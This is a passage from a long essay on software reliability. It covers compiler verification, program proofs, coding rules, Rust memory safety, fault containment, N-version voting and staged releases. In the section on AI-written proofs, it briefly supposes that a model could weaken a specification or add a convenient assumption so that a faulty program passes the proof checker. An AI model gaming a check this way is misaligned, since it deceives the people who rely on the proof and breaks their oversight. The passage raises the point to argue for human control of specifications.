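Compilers offer an unusual chance to see whether proofs make a practical difference, because many teams have written compilers that do the same job. CompCert is a compiler for most of C, and its main author, Xavier Leroy, proved that the instructions it produces behave as the original program specifies. In 2009 he estimated that the compiler and proof together took about 42,000 lines and three person-years. The proof relies on mathematical descriptions of C and the processor, and it covers only programs whose meaning the rules of C define. It also left some of the first and last stages of translation unproved.

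For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong instructions for others.

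CompCert had faults too, but in different places. Compilers do much of their rewriting in a middle stage, where they rearrange a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues, quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), called it "striking" that CompCert had none of the bugs they had found in this stage of all the other compilers. The errors they did find in CompCert were outside what the proof covered. One, like the Ariane 5 failure, involved a number too large for 16 bits. The number had to fit in a field of a processor instruction, and the formal description of the processor had omitted that limit.

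Random testing can't show that CompCert's middle stage, or that of any other compiler, is free of faults. The comparison is still persuasive, because the same tool tested all the compilers in the same way and found no faults in the part of CompCert that the proof covered. The evidence would be stronger if the tests had included more than one verified compiler, since an exceptionally careful author might have made fewer mistakes even without a proof.

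### The dispute over program proofs

Long before either project, many computer scientists doubted that such proofs were worth much. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the theorem elsewhere, which brings mistakes to light. A proof that a program is correct, they said, never goes through this process, because it is long and dull and hardly anyone will want to read it.

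Parnas made a similar point in his 1985 essays on missile defence. He wrote that proofs are reliable when they are small, well polished and carefully read, but not when they are large, complex and read only by their author. The proofs he had seen were all for programs of well under 500 lines that did neatly defined mathematical tasks. He knew of no way to prove a program correct when unknown parts of the hardware might fail. He also thought it "inconceivable" that anyone could convincingly prove even a small portion of the missile defence software correct.

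seL4 answers part of this. Its verified code is at least fifteen times as long as the programs Parnas had in mind, and it does the untidy work of a real operating system. No one has to read 3,500 pages with care, because a program checks every step. People do have to trust the checker, but its essential part is small, and many unrelated projects use it, so it gets much of the scrutiny that De Millo and his colleagues thought program proofs would never receive. It is a nice turn that the post quoting the CompCert result appeared on Lipton's own blog.

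The checker can still be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini raised this in 1993, adding that if someone finds a mistake in a proof, the program's true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. They thought better techniques could greatly reduce the problem. In their 2011 article, they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. A proof certainly counts in a program's favour, but without such figures nobody can say by how much.

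The most lasting objection to proofs is that they only check a program against a written specification, which may be wrong. Jackson gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw in 1993. Its software had to prevent the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so its designers required it to disable reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning. The runway was wet, and the aircraft skimmed over the water without its wheels turning. The software disabled reverse thrust as required, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. A proof would have confirmed that the program met its specification. If Leveson is right that the requirements were at fault in every software-related accident she had seen, such proofs would have prevented none of them.

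Jackson's remedy is to state the critical property in terms of the world, here that the aircraft is on the ground. Anyone who wants to use wheel rotation as a substitute must then justify the assumption that the two always go together. The designers might still have accepted that assumption, but it would have been written down for someone to question.

People can also check a specification by proving that it has certain properties. The seL4 team did this when it proved that the kernel enforces its access rules. Many people can judge a short rule, such as that one program may not change another's memory without permission, although few can judge a long description of everything a kernel does. This kind of check works for properties that people can state briefly and exactly. Nobody could state such properties for Parnas's missile defence system, because nobody knew what the enemy's weapons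 and decoys would look like.

Shaw doubts that specifications will ever contain everything that matters, because so much of it is knowledge that people have never written down or do not know they have. In one of her examples, an engineer named Binns was responsible for a component that measured wafers in a semiconductor factory. When Binns changed some data that the component collected for its own use, other teams complained because they had come to depend on that data. Even correcting a bug could cause trouble, because users who had compensated for the error kept doing so after it was gone. A valid proof that the corrected component met its specification would not have helped these users, who were in the same position as the pharmacy's accountant.

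Tests can sometimes catch what a proof leaves out, because they run the real program on real hardware and may include the people who use it. At the pharmacy, a proof would have found the missing fourth digit, but it was less likely to show that the change affected the accountant. Someone who tried the new ticket machine for two days and asked each member of staff whether anything looked odd could have learned that from her.

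### Proofs written by AI

According to the seL4 post, labour is the main reason verification is expensive, because people wrote most of the proof by hand. A language model that could write proofs would therefore reduce this cost. It might help most after a program changes, when much of the old proof still works and somebody has to find and fix the steps that fail.

The reliability of a machine-checked proof depends little on whether a person or a model wrote it, because the checking program accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. Even if a model fails a hundred times before it produces a proof that passes, those failures don't weaken the proof. Shaw argues that generative AI produces predictions, so any assurance about its output can only be a statement of probability. That is true of a model's opinion that some code is correct, and of model-written code that nobody has checked, but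 not of a proof that has passed the checker.

Proof checking gives no such protection if the model can also alter what it has to prove. The model could weaken the specification until a faulty program satisfies it, or add a convenient assumption. For example, it could get the pharmacy's new version past the checker by assuming that no ticket number ever exceeds 999. People can leave the steps of the proof to the machine, but they need to set the specification and the permitted assumptions themselves, and review any change to either as carefully as a change to the program.

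Rice's theorem applies to AI like any other procedure, so no model will be able to judge every edit. A more practical limit is that a model can prove only what someone has stated. The seL4 team spent a person-year on one small change, mostly on proof work that a machine might one day do in an afternoon. But it would still take just as long to find out what the accountant does with the last ticket of the day.

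## Rules for writing and dividing programs so that changes stay local

An edit is easier to test or prove correct if its effects are confined to a small part of the program. Programmers can arrange this in advance by avoiding some of what a programming language allows. Engineers who work with steel have less need to set such limits for themselves, because the material's physical properties already limit what they can build. For example, if they keep adding decks to a bridge, it becomes too heavy to stand.

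### The curse of flexibility

Leveson argues in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that physical constraints limit the complexity of physical systems but not of programs, so people have to limit it themselves. She calls this the "curse of flexibility". A complicated design is as easy to write as a clean one, and probably easier, and there is no simple way to tell when one more feature will make the program too complicated to trust. Engineers often use computers to escape the limits of mechanical parts. NASA expected its Mars Science Laboratory to rely on more software than all earlier missions to Mars combined.

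*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarises Leveson's argument that the limit on a design has shifted from the strength of materials to people's intellectual capabilities. Programs reach that second limit early. Leveson's model of the collision avoidance logic in American airliners had about 10^40 states, far more than any designer could think through. She also describes an aircraft whose stall warning could come late if the stall began while the flaps were moving. Every component met its specification, and the problem came from a combination the designers had not considered.

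Each rule that programmers have proposed in response limits what they can do, but should prevent a surprise that matters more than the lost freedom. The rules don't correct wrong requirements, which Leveson considers the usual cause of software-related accidents.

### Fewer ways to jump

Many older programming languages have a *go to* statement, which sends the computer to any other line of the program. The delivery firm could use it to add up the charges for a batch of parcels:

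```
10  total = 0
20  if no parcels are left, go to 70
30  take the next parcel
40  if it weighs less than 2,000 grams, go to 60
50  total = total + 9, then go to 20
60  total = total + 4, then go to 20
70  print total
```

*Structured programming* replaces such jumps with a few fixed patterns, such as a choice between two actions or a repetition:

```
total = 0
for each parcel:
    if it weighs less than 2,000 grams:
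        total = total + 4
    otherwise:
        total = total + 9
print total
```

Both versions print the same total. Suppose the firm decides to charge £4 for returned parcels, and a programmer working on line 900 saves typing by writing "go to 60". The computer adds £4 as intended, but then continues at line 20, looks for more parcels and prints an unwanted total. If someone later raises the price in line 60 to £5, the charge for returns rises too, and nothing near line 60 shows that line 900 depends on it. In the second version, no other line can jump into the middle of the loop, so a reader can tell when the program adds £4 by looking at the two lines above.

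Dijkstra's *A Case against the GO TO Statement*, published in 1968, argues that the text of a program should correspond as closely as possible to its running, because people are fairly good at understanding fixed relations but poor at picturing a process that unfolds in time. His example is a program that counts the people in a room by adding 1 to a number n whenever someone enters. After someone enters but before the program adds 1, n is one too low, so what n means depends on how far the program has got.

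Without jumps, a reader can describe a program's progress by a place in the text, the current round of each loop, and the place from which each function was called. With unrestricted jumps, the only dependable measure may be the number of steps since the program started. That number is exact but almost useless, because nobody can easily tell at which of 40,000 steps the variable n is one too low. More generally, Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that programmers must organise a computation so that their limited powers are enough to guarantee its result.

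His evidence was his observation that worse programmers used more *go to* statements. In *An Empirical Study of Goto in C Code from GitHub Repositories*, Nagappan, Robbes and colleagues studied how programmers use the statement today. Of 2,150,387 C files, 11.47% contained at least one. In a sample of 384 files that contained the statement, about 80% used it to handle errors and about 40% to clean up at the end of a function, with some doing both. The researchers also followed six large projects after a release. In four of them, no bug fix removed or altered a *go to*, and in the other two only a dozen fixes did.

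Nagappan and colleagues conclude that the *go to* statement does not appear to be harmful in practice. The data support this for disciplined jumps but can't show the effect of undisciplined ones, because most of the programmers studied avoided the kind that Dijkstra feared, perhaps on his advice. Counting fixes that touch a *go to* also misses failures that programmers repaired by changing another line. Nagappan and colleagues mention a well-known exception, a security fault in Apple's iOS 7. Somebody had duplicated a line that jumped to the clean-up code, which is a common and accepted use of *go to*, and the second copy made the program skip a check on whether a server was genuine.

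### Hiding the decisions that may change

Structured programming makes the inside of a module easier to follow, but it doesn't specify where one module should end and the next begin. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide a program that lists each line of a text under every one of its words. The program repeatedly moves the first word of a line to the end, so "Paint dries slowly" also produces "dries slowly Paint" and "slowly Paint dries". It then sorts all the resulting lines alphabetically and prints them.

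The obvious division follows the steps of the work, with one module each for reading, shifting, sorting and printing, and a fifth to run the others in order. All of them depend on how the lines are laid out in memory. Parnas's alternative is *information hiding*, in which each module hides one design decision from the others. An extra module stores the lines, and only that module depends on how they are stored. The others must call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line 7.

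Parnas listed five decisions that might well change and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | Modules to edit, divided by steps | Modules to edit, divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Keeping all lines in memory at once | 5 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | 5 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
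| Recording where shifted lines start instead of storing them in full | 3 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| Sorting the whole list before printing | at least 2 of 5 | 1 of 6 |

Making all five changes would require editing modules at least 16 times under the first division and five times under the second. The two divisions could produce exactly the same program for the computer to run, so the difference affects only the people who write, read and change the program.

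Hiding a module's data helps keep changes local, but programmers working on other modules lose direct access to that data, even when they can see how to use it. The program may also run more slowly because modules constantly call each other for small pieces of information. Parnas proposed a tool that would copy the called instructions to where the program needs them, and modern compilers often do this automatically.

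The comparison is closer to a demonstration than a test, because a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two and Parnas chose the five changes himself. Other changes can favour the division by steps. If customers wanted a page number beside each printed line, that division would need edits to only two modules. The reading module could save the page numbers in a new table, and the printing module could look them up, since every shifted line already carries the number of its original. Under information hiding, the reading, storage and printing modules would all need edits.

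Parnas also found a mistake in his own version. He had specified in the shifting module's interface that the shifted lines would come in a particular order, although no other module needed that order. This ruled out a later version that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start, which would have made sorting unnecessary. Every unnecessary guarantee in an interface prevents some future change, and Hyrum's law suggests that users would have come to rely on the order even if he had not specified it.

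He advised starting with a list of difficult decisions and decisions likely to change, then designing a module around each. At the pharmacy, the list might have included how ticket numbers run. One module would then have determined both when the count restarts and how many digits the screen needs, and the second programmer would have seen the limit of 999 there.

### Rules that a tool can check

Good judgement about boundaries is hard to enforce, and many organisations also rely on written coding rules. Holzmann, who worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, observed in *The Power of 10* that most such guidelines contain well over a hundred rules, some with questionable justification. He proposed just ten for safety-critical programs written in C. According to NASA, these were meant to be easy to remember, clearly related to risk, and possible to verify.

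The first rule bans *go to* statements and *recursion*, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions. Recursion makes some calculations very short to write, but without it no chain of calls can loop back to an earlier function, so a tool can follow every chain to its end. If the most demanding chain consists of four functions that need 200, 300, 500 and 100 bytes of working memory, the program will never need more than 1,100 bytes for its calls.

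Another of Holzmann's rules requires a fixed upper limit on the number of iterations in every loop. A tool can then tell that the loop will stop, despite Turing's result about halting, because a loop limited to 1,000 iterations must stop if each iteration does. An open-ended search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would break this rule.

One rule in the list on captnemo.in forbids a program from requesting more memory once it has started up. A tool can then calculate the program's total memory before it runs, and a leak like Apache's 80 bytes per request cannot occur. However, programmers have to choose every limit in advance. Cloudflare's bot module reserved its memory this way, and it crashed when a file listed more than 200 features. The rule prevents slow failures from leaks, but it can cause sudden ones unless programmers also decide what the program should do when it reaches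 a limit.

Other rules limit functions to 60 lines, so that a person can read each one whole, and require an average of at least two *assertions* per function. An assertion checks, while the program runs, that something the programmer assumed is true. If the pharmacy's screen module had asserted that the number was at most 999, the program could have reported the problem instead of showing 000.

JPL's standard for flight software written in C cites Holzmann's rules and MISRA C, a set of guidelines that began in the motor industry. MISRA C restricts programmers to a safer part of the language, for instance by limiting automatic conversions between number types that could lose part of a value. SPARK restricts the language Ada in a similar way, but goes further. It generally forbids two names for the same piece of memory if the program can change it through one of them, because a tool that can't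 keep track of such names can prove very little about the program. With that restriction, tools can prove that no number in a program becomes too large for its format.

Such a tool would have listed the velocity conversion on Ariane 5 as unproved until the developers stated a maximum velocity. They might well have entered the maximum for Ariane 4. But the assumption would then have been in the code, and someone reusing that code for a faster rocket would have been more likely to find it there than in the project's documents.

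These rules verifiably make programs easier to analyse, but it is harder to establish that they reduce failures, because teams that accept strict rules probably also test more carefully than others. NASA reports that developers at JPL reacted positively to the rules, but this is weak evidence. Applying the rules to an old program can do harm because it means editing code that works. If those edits went wrong as often as one-line changes did in the Lucent telephone software, correcting 1,000 harmless violations could add almost 40 faults. The rules are therefore most useful to teams that adopt them before writing any code.

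### Keeping out of the wrong memory

C and C++ let a program read and write memory with few checks, and leave the programmer to keep each access within bounds. A program has *memory safety* if it cannot access memory past the end of a piece of data or use memory it has already released. The Heartbleed bug allowed reads past the end, and the SQL Slammer worm exploited a bug that allowed writes past the end. These faults cause some of the most obscure ripple effects, because an edit to one module can corrupt data in another with no visible connection to it.

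The Rust language prevents most of them by restricting how parts of a program share data. Each piece of data has one owner, which can lend it to others. The compiler rejects a program if one part could change the data while another is reading it, or could use it after the owner has discarded it. It also rejects some safe designs because it can't recognise them as safe. For these, and for jobs such as controlling hardware, programmers can mark a block of code as *unsafe* and take responsibility for certain operations themselves.

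Google has been writing new parts of its Android operating system in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety faults made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit) for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Android's developers also use other defences, so Rust may not account for the whole fall.

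Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. One case is very little to base a rate on. But if the true rate were as high as one per million lines, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding one or fewer, and even that rate would be a thousand times lower than the rate for C and C++.

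The difference in age between the Rust code and the C and C++ code could matter more than chance. Attackers and researchers have had many years to search the old C and C++ code, whereas most of the Rust code is recent, and the figures count only vulnerabilities that have been found. The figures for unsafe blocks suggest that age is not the whole explanation. These blocks make up about 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If they were as faulty as the old C code, they should contain about 200 vulnerabilities, and it would be surprising if Google had found only one. Vander Stoep suggests that programmers keep unsafe code in small enclosed pieces and review it more closely, and that most of Rust's checks still apply inside it.

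Google also found that developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. The comparison covers only Android's own platform developers, many of whom write both languages, so the differences aren't simply due to programmer skill.

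These are the company's own figures. The published charts of withdrawals have no scale, so the rates could be 4% and 1%, or 0.4% and 0.1%. A more serious objection is that the Rust changes may have been easier. Much of the Rust code is new, and the people who wrote it may still remember why they wrote it that way, while a C++ change may have to fit into code that other people wrote fifteen years ago. A fairer test would compare new Rust modules with new C++ modules that do similar work, and follow both for several years.

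Memory safety also does not prevent most of the failures in the earlier sections. Cloudflare's engineers had written their bot module in Rust. The compiler could ensure that the module never wrote outside its reserved memory, but not that the engineers had reserved enough.

### Combining parts that work

A system can fail even if every module in it is well written. In *Fundamental Trustworthiness Principles*, Neumann (2017) separates two problems. *Composability* means that the parts keep their existing properties when combined. *Compositionality* concerns properties that appear only in the whole, such as safety, which nobody can evaluate one component at a time. He mentions TLS 1.2, a protocol that encrypts internet traffic, where client and server programs failed in surprising ways when combined, in essentially all the popular versions.

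Neumann discusses twelve principles for building trustworthy systems, ten of which Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. One of them, *fail-safe defaults*, resembles the rule for the reactor that starts with every measurement tripped. Another, *least privilege*, gives each program access only to what its job requires. If the delivery firm's label printer has no permission to alter prices, editing its software can't corrupt them. However, somebody has to grant a new permission whenever the job changes, as Cloudflare's engineers were doing on the day of their outage.

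The principles can conflict. *Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as simple as possible, while *least common mechanism* means minimizing what several users share and depend on. Suppose the delivery firm's shop and its returns desk both calculate prices. One shared calculation is simpler and needs only one edit when prices rise, but a mistake in that edit affects both. Separate calculations keep a mistake in one from affecting the other, though somebody may forget to update one of them. Neumann therefore describes these as principles, not fixed rules.

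Bernstein and Yuhas likewise want designs to be simple and concise, arguing that simplicity makes software more reliable and conciseness makes it quicker and cheaper to build. They also require a program to survive minor flaws, shut down in an orderly way when in serious trouble, and always produce the same kind of output from the same kind of input. Consistent output makes edits easier to check, because a tester comparing the old and new versions can attribute any difference to the edit. Simplicity is harder to enforce than a 60-line limit, which a tool can check, because two reviewers may disagree about which of two designs is simpler. Neumann also warns against pretending that unavoidable complexity has gone away.

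Neumann also quotes the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who accepted that willpower can work better than mechanical enforcement but thought it always becomes inadequate once a system is large enough. Neumann's main example of enforcement is CHERI, a processor design that checks every use of memory against explicit permissions. He says it lets old and even malicious code run beside highly secure code without harming it. Such enforcement protects a system from programmers who forget the rules, but somebody still has to divide the program sensibly and decide which permissions each part gets.

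### Why well-structured programs stay rare

Most of these principles are about half a century old. In *Principled Assuredly Trustworthy Composable Architectures*, Neumann (2004) wrote that the principles had survived despite being "widely ignored in practice", while faults such as writing past the end of a block of memory seemed to persist forever.

Programmers can also follow a rule without benefiting from it. Dijkstra warned against removing jumps more or less mechanically, because the result would be no clearer than the original. Similarly, a programmer can meet Holzmann's limit by splitting a 180-line function into three 60-line functions, but if all three alter the same data, the reader has to look in three places instead of one. Nagappan and colleagues quote a later remark by Dijkstra that others were "making a religion" out of his advice, as if a single trick could solve the conceptual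 problems of programming.

Parnas (1996), in *Why software jewels are rare*, asked why he so seldom found a program that was well structured and easy to change. One reason he gave was that customers keep asking for features nobody anticipated, and repeated modification to add them damages the structure. With information hiding, a designer can hide only the decisions she expects to change, so a wrong guess leaves her with the extra effort and little of the benefit. Parnas still accepted such features, but he wanted designers to add them in a way that let other people ignore or delete them.

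Compatibility causes similar trouble. Users want a new program to open their old files and work with their old printers, so its designers have to include features they would otherwise have left out. Parnas noted that the designers of admired systems were often free of such commercial pressures and could learn from other people's mistakes. One of those systems, built by Dijkstra's group, was too slow for many of its intended users.

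Parnas reported that one of his own projects never produced the running program his team wanted, though it yielded many useful publications on design. With the US Navy's support, the small team tried to rewrite the flight software of the A-7E attack aircraft as a model of good structure, without changing the hardware or what the pilot saw. They wanted most of the code to be independent of the particular computer. The existing program was unstructured and poorly documented, but its programmers had fitted it into a very small memory by choosing manually which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers. The team never found an automatic method that did this well enough. Memory is far cheaper now, though Parnas noted in 1996 that expectations had grown as computers improved.

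He also doubted that new languages would help. He had seen good programs in C and in the processor's own instructions, and bad ones in every language. He compared a language that prevents errors to a knife that cuts meat but not hands. The Android figures, despite their weaknesses, are considerable evidence against him on memory safety. They don't refute his wider claim, because a Rust compiler will accept a program in which a change to the storage format requires edits to every module.

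Parnas mainly recommended spending more time on the structure before writing any code. This is hard to justify to a manager with a deadline, because it delays the work now and helps only if the program is changed later. Owners of old programs face an even harder choice about whether to replace them. Parnas reports that people working on the US telephone system thought they could replace its 25 million lines of code with a small fraction of that if they started again. A new program would probably be easier to change, but it would have no record of reliable service, and its developers might have to rediscover years of corrections already made to the old one.

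## Ways to limit the damage when a change goes wrong

Good structure makes harmful edits less likely, but even careful programmers make some. A second group of constraints limits the damage those edits can do. The goal is *containment*, which means keeping a failure in one part of a system from spreading to the rest.

### Fuses, limits and guards

Candea proposes that programmers write and enforce *invariants*, conditions that always hold, so that they can reason about software as electricians reason about wiring. Physical laws let an electrician work out how much current a wire can safely carry and fit a fuse that melts before the current reaches that limit. Candea observes that software mostly works well under the conditions its programmers expected, so it may be easier to guarantee those conditions than to find every fault.

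His first device is an *input fuse*, a small separate filter that drops any input the programmers did not plan for. It can limit the length, content or arrival rate of messages. On the morning of 11 September 2001, requests for CNN's front page rose from 1,400 to 3,800 a second within 15 minutes, and the site collapsed. Candea says CNN's system could have handled the day's peak, which CNN put at more than 30,000 requests a second, but could not adapt quickly enough. A fuse that limited how fast requests could increase would have turned some readers away but kept the site running for the others.

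The second way is to stop any program that exceeds its allotted memory or time. For example, a web server can set a time limit for each request and cancel any that exceed it. The visitor whose request is canceled gets an error message, and the server can use the freed memory for everyone else.

The third is an *output guard*, which checks a module's result before any other module uses it. Checking a result is often much easier than producing it. For example, a computer can take a very long time to find the prime factors of a large number, but it can check them quickly by multiplying them together. If the check fails, the guard stops the module, so the rest of the system gets no result rather than a faulty one.

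A clean stop helps only if the rest of the system can work without the part that stopped, and neither Ariane 5 nor Cloudflare's network could. A designer who adds a fuse must therefore also decide what the system does after the fuse blows. Candea did not measure how many failures his proposed devices would prevent.

He also argues that predictable behaviour can be worth more than a better average. In his example, one web service recovers from a failure in 6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, and another always takes 8. He cites research suggesting that people wait about 8 seconds for a web page before they lose patience. If the first service's recovery times follow a bell curve, about one in five will exceed that limit, while the second service's never will. The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on the limit. If people gave up after 7 seconds, every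 recovery by the second service would take too long, compared with about a third of those by the first.

### Restarting before the trouble starts

Some faults, such as Apache's memory leak, do damage slowly. *Software rejuvenation* means restarting the affected program from a clean state before the damage causes a failure.

Bernstein and Kintala cite a Patriot missile system failure as one that restarts could have prevented. The system's computer lost a little accuracy whenever it converted its running time into the form it needed for calculations, and the error grew the longer it ran. Israeli data showed that after eight hours, the window in which the radar looked for an incoming missile had shifted by 20%. After about 20 hours, the shift would reach 50% and the system would lose the target. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery in Dhahran that had been running for about 100 hours missed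 a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A few days earlier, the Patriot project office had warned users about "very long" running times without saying how long that was. Bernstein and Kintala point out that restarting the system every eight hours, when no targets were in view, would have avoided the problem without correcting the code.

The interval between restarts matters because every restart interrupts the service. Bernstein and Kintala describe a system that is safe for an average of ten days after a restart and then fails about once every three months. An unexpected failure takes two hours to repair. A planned restart takes ten minutes, but it gives about ten days without risk, which prevents about a ninth of a failure, or 13 minutes of downtime. If the restart took 15 minutes, it would increase the total downtime.

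The article's formula gives about 7.2 hours of downtime a year for this system without planned restarts. With a restart about two weeks after the system becomes liable to fail, it gives about 6.7 hours, although the article prints 6.36. The reduction is modest, but planned restarts have a further benefit because an operator can schedule them for the middle of the night, while a failure may come at noon.

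Operators can also restart a program when measurements suggest trouble. Hanmer (2010), in a paper also called *Software Rejuvenation*, gives the example of a monitoring tool that restarts a web server if it uses more than 80% of the processor's time in five successive checks. This avoids unnecessary restarts, but operators must know which measurement rises before the failure.

The first system to use rejuvenation throughout was one that collected billing data for most of the regional telephone companies in the United States. IBM later built the technique into software for managing groups of servers. Engineers also planned to use it on a NASA mission to Pluto, and an analysis found that it would be best to restart every 31.2 weeks during the 12-year cruise. NASA cancelled that mission in 2000, so the hundredfold gain in reliability that Bernstein and Kintala report for it comes from a model.

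Rejuvenation does not help with faults that cause the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. Restarting Cloudflare's machines could not have fixed them while they kept loading the same oversized file. Rejuvenation can also hide a fault that ought to be corrected. Each restart gave the pharmacy's staff another six days, and a manager might reasonably have made restarting a weekly routine without ever learning about the three-digit limit.

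### Several versions and a vote

Hardware engineers often install three copies of a part and accept the result that at least two of them agree on. Three copies of one program would share every fault, so in *N-version programming* separate teams write their own programs from the same specification. The technique assumes that software built differently should fail differently (Torres-Pomales, *Software Fault Tolerance*, 2000). If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

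Engineers already used this idea in the 1980s. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if the programs' results differed for too long. Swedish State Railways used two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs' results differed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working alone from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output values differed from that of a program they trusted.

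Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. The excess was much larger for some pairs. One program failed 2,297 times and another failed 936 times, so by chance they should have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times, although people at different universities wrote them.

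Different people made the same mistakes on the hard parts of the problem. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the comparison had limited precision. More than one student overlooked a way three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson judged that none of the shared faults they found came from the specification, which other researchers had already used and corrected.

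This undermines the calculation that gave three failures in a million, because multiplying the failure rates of the parts gives the failure rate of the whole system only if the parts fail independently. Testing the combined system instead would take impractically long, just as it would for a single program held to the same standard. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

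Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment covered only one problem, that the programs were at most 1,004 lines long, and that most of the students had little professional experience. Avižienis and some of his former students, who had developed and promoted the method, objected that better development practice would reduce shared faults, and cited their own experiments. Knight and Leveson answered that such claims need evidence. They said that voting might deliver less reliability than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

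Voting now takes much less human work to try, because AI coding agents can write dozens of versions in place of human teams. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents from five systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115.

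The most common mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be enormous when the points form a long, thin triangle. This mistake appeared in programs written in Python, Rust and Pascal, so using a different language gave little protection.

Ron and colleagues still consider voting useful. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a voting group of three failed 131 times. But one program accounted for 10,469 failures, and without it the average for single programs falls to about 173. Much of the benefit came from outvoting that program, which a longer acceptance test would probably have rejected. Voting could not correct the mistake about the circle when two members of a group shared it.

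Voting also makes later changes more work, because developers must edit every version for each new requirement. If the requirement itself is wrong, all the teams will build the wrong thing, and voting won't catch the error because the versions will agree.

### A simple controller in reserve

A second program gives better protection if it does a different job from the first. An output guard for a sorting program only has to check whether the list is in order, so it is unlikely to share that program's mistakes. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) extends this idea to whole systems.

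He begins with sorting. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to prove correct and a slow one that she has proved correct. She lets the fast program rearrange a list's items but gives it no means of adding, deleting or altering any. When it finishes, a checker, also proved correct, goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, whatever mistakes the fast program contains, so the engineer can rewrite that program as often as she likes without proving anything about the new version.

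Controlling an aircraft is harder, because nobody can quickly check whether a command is the best one. Sha's *Simplex architecture* uses an easier check, whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state from which a simple, trusted controller could keep it stable. The system carries out the complex controller's command only if it passes this check. Otherwise, it rejects the command and the simple controller can take over. The system may still carry out a poor command, but only one from which the simple controller can recover.

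Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range the secondary one can handle. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the result as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

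The arrangement works only under three conditions. Faults in the complex program must not be able to corrupt the simple program or the mechanism that switches between them, so the two programs cannot freely share memory. The simple program must always get enough processor time to act in time to prevent harm. It must also work correctly despite every kind of fault the designers chose to guard against.

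A small edit can easily break the second condition. If a new feature makes the complex controller respond a tenth of a second later, the aircraft may already have left the recoverable range by the time the simple controller takes over. Engineers also have to recalculate that range if they fit heavier engines, because it depends on the aircraft. Many programs can't use this approach at all, because no simple version can do the essential job. A delivery firm could fall back on charging £9 for every parcel, but it is hard to imagine an equivalent for a word processor.

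### Giving the new version to a few machines first

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a few machines or users, watches what happens, and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. If something does, it returns to the previous version, which is called a *rollback*. The company can do this without predicting the effect of the change or understanding the fault, as long as it notices the failure in time.

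CrowdStrike sells security software whose central part, the *sensor*, runs in the Windows kernel, where a crash stops the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already released new sensor code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also sent out data files to help sensors recognise new kinds of attack. It considered these files configuration data rather than code, and did not apply the same precautions to them.

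On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a file of new rules for its security sensor to all its Windows customers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the resulting crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. The definition of one type of rule listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. Every earlier rule of this type, including those in the tests, accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value in that field. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, it went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

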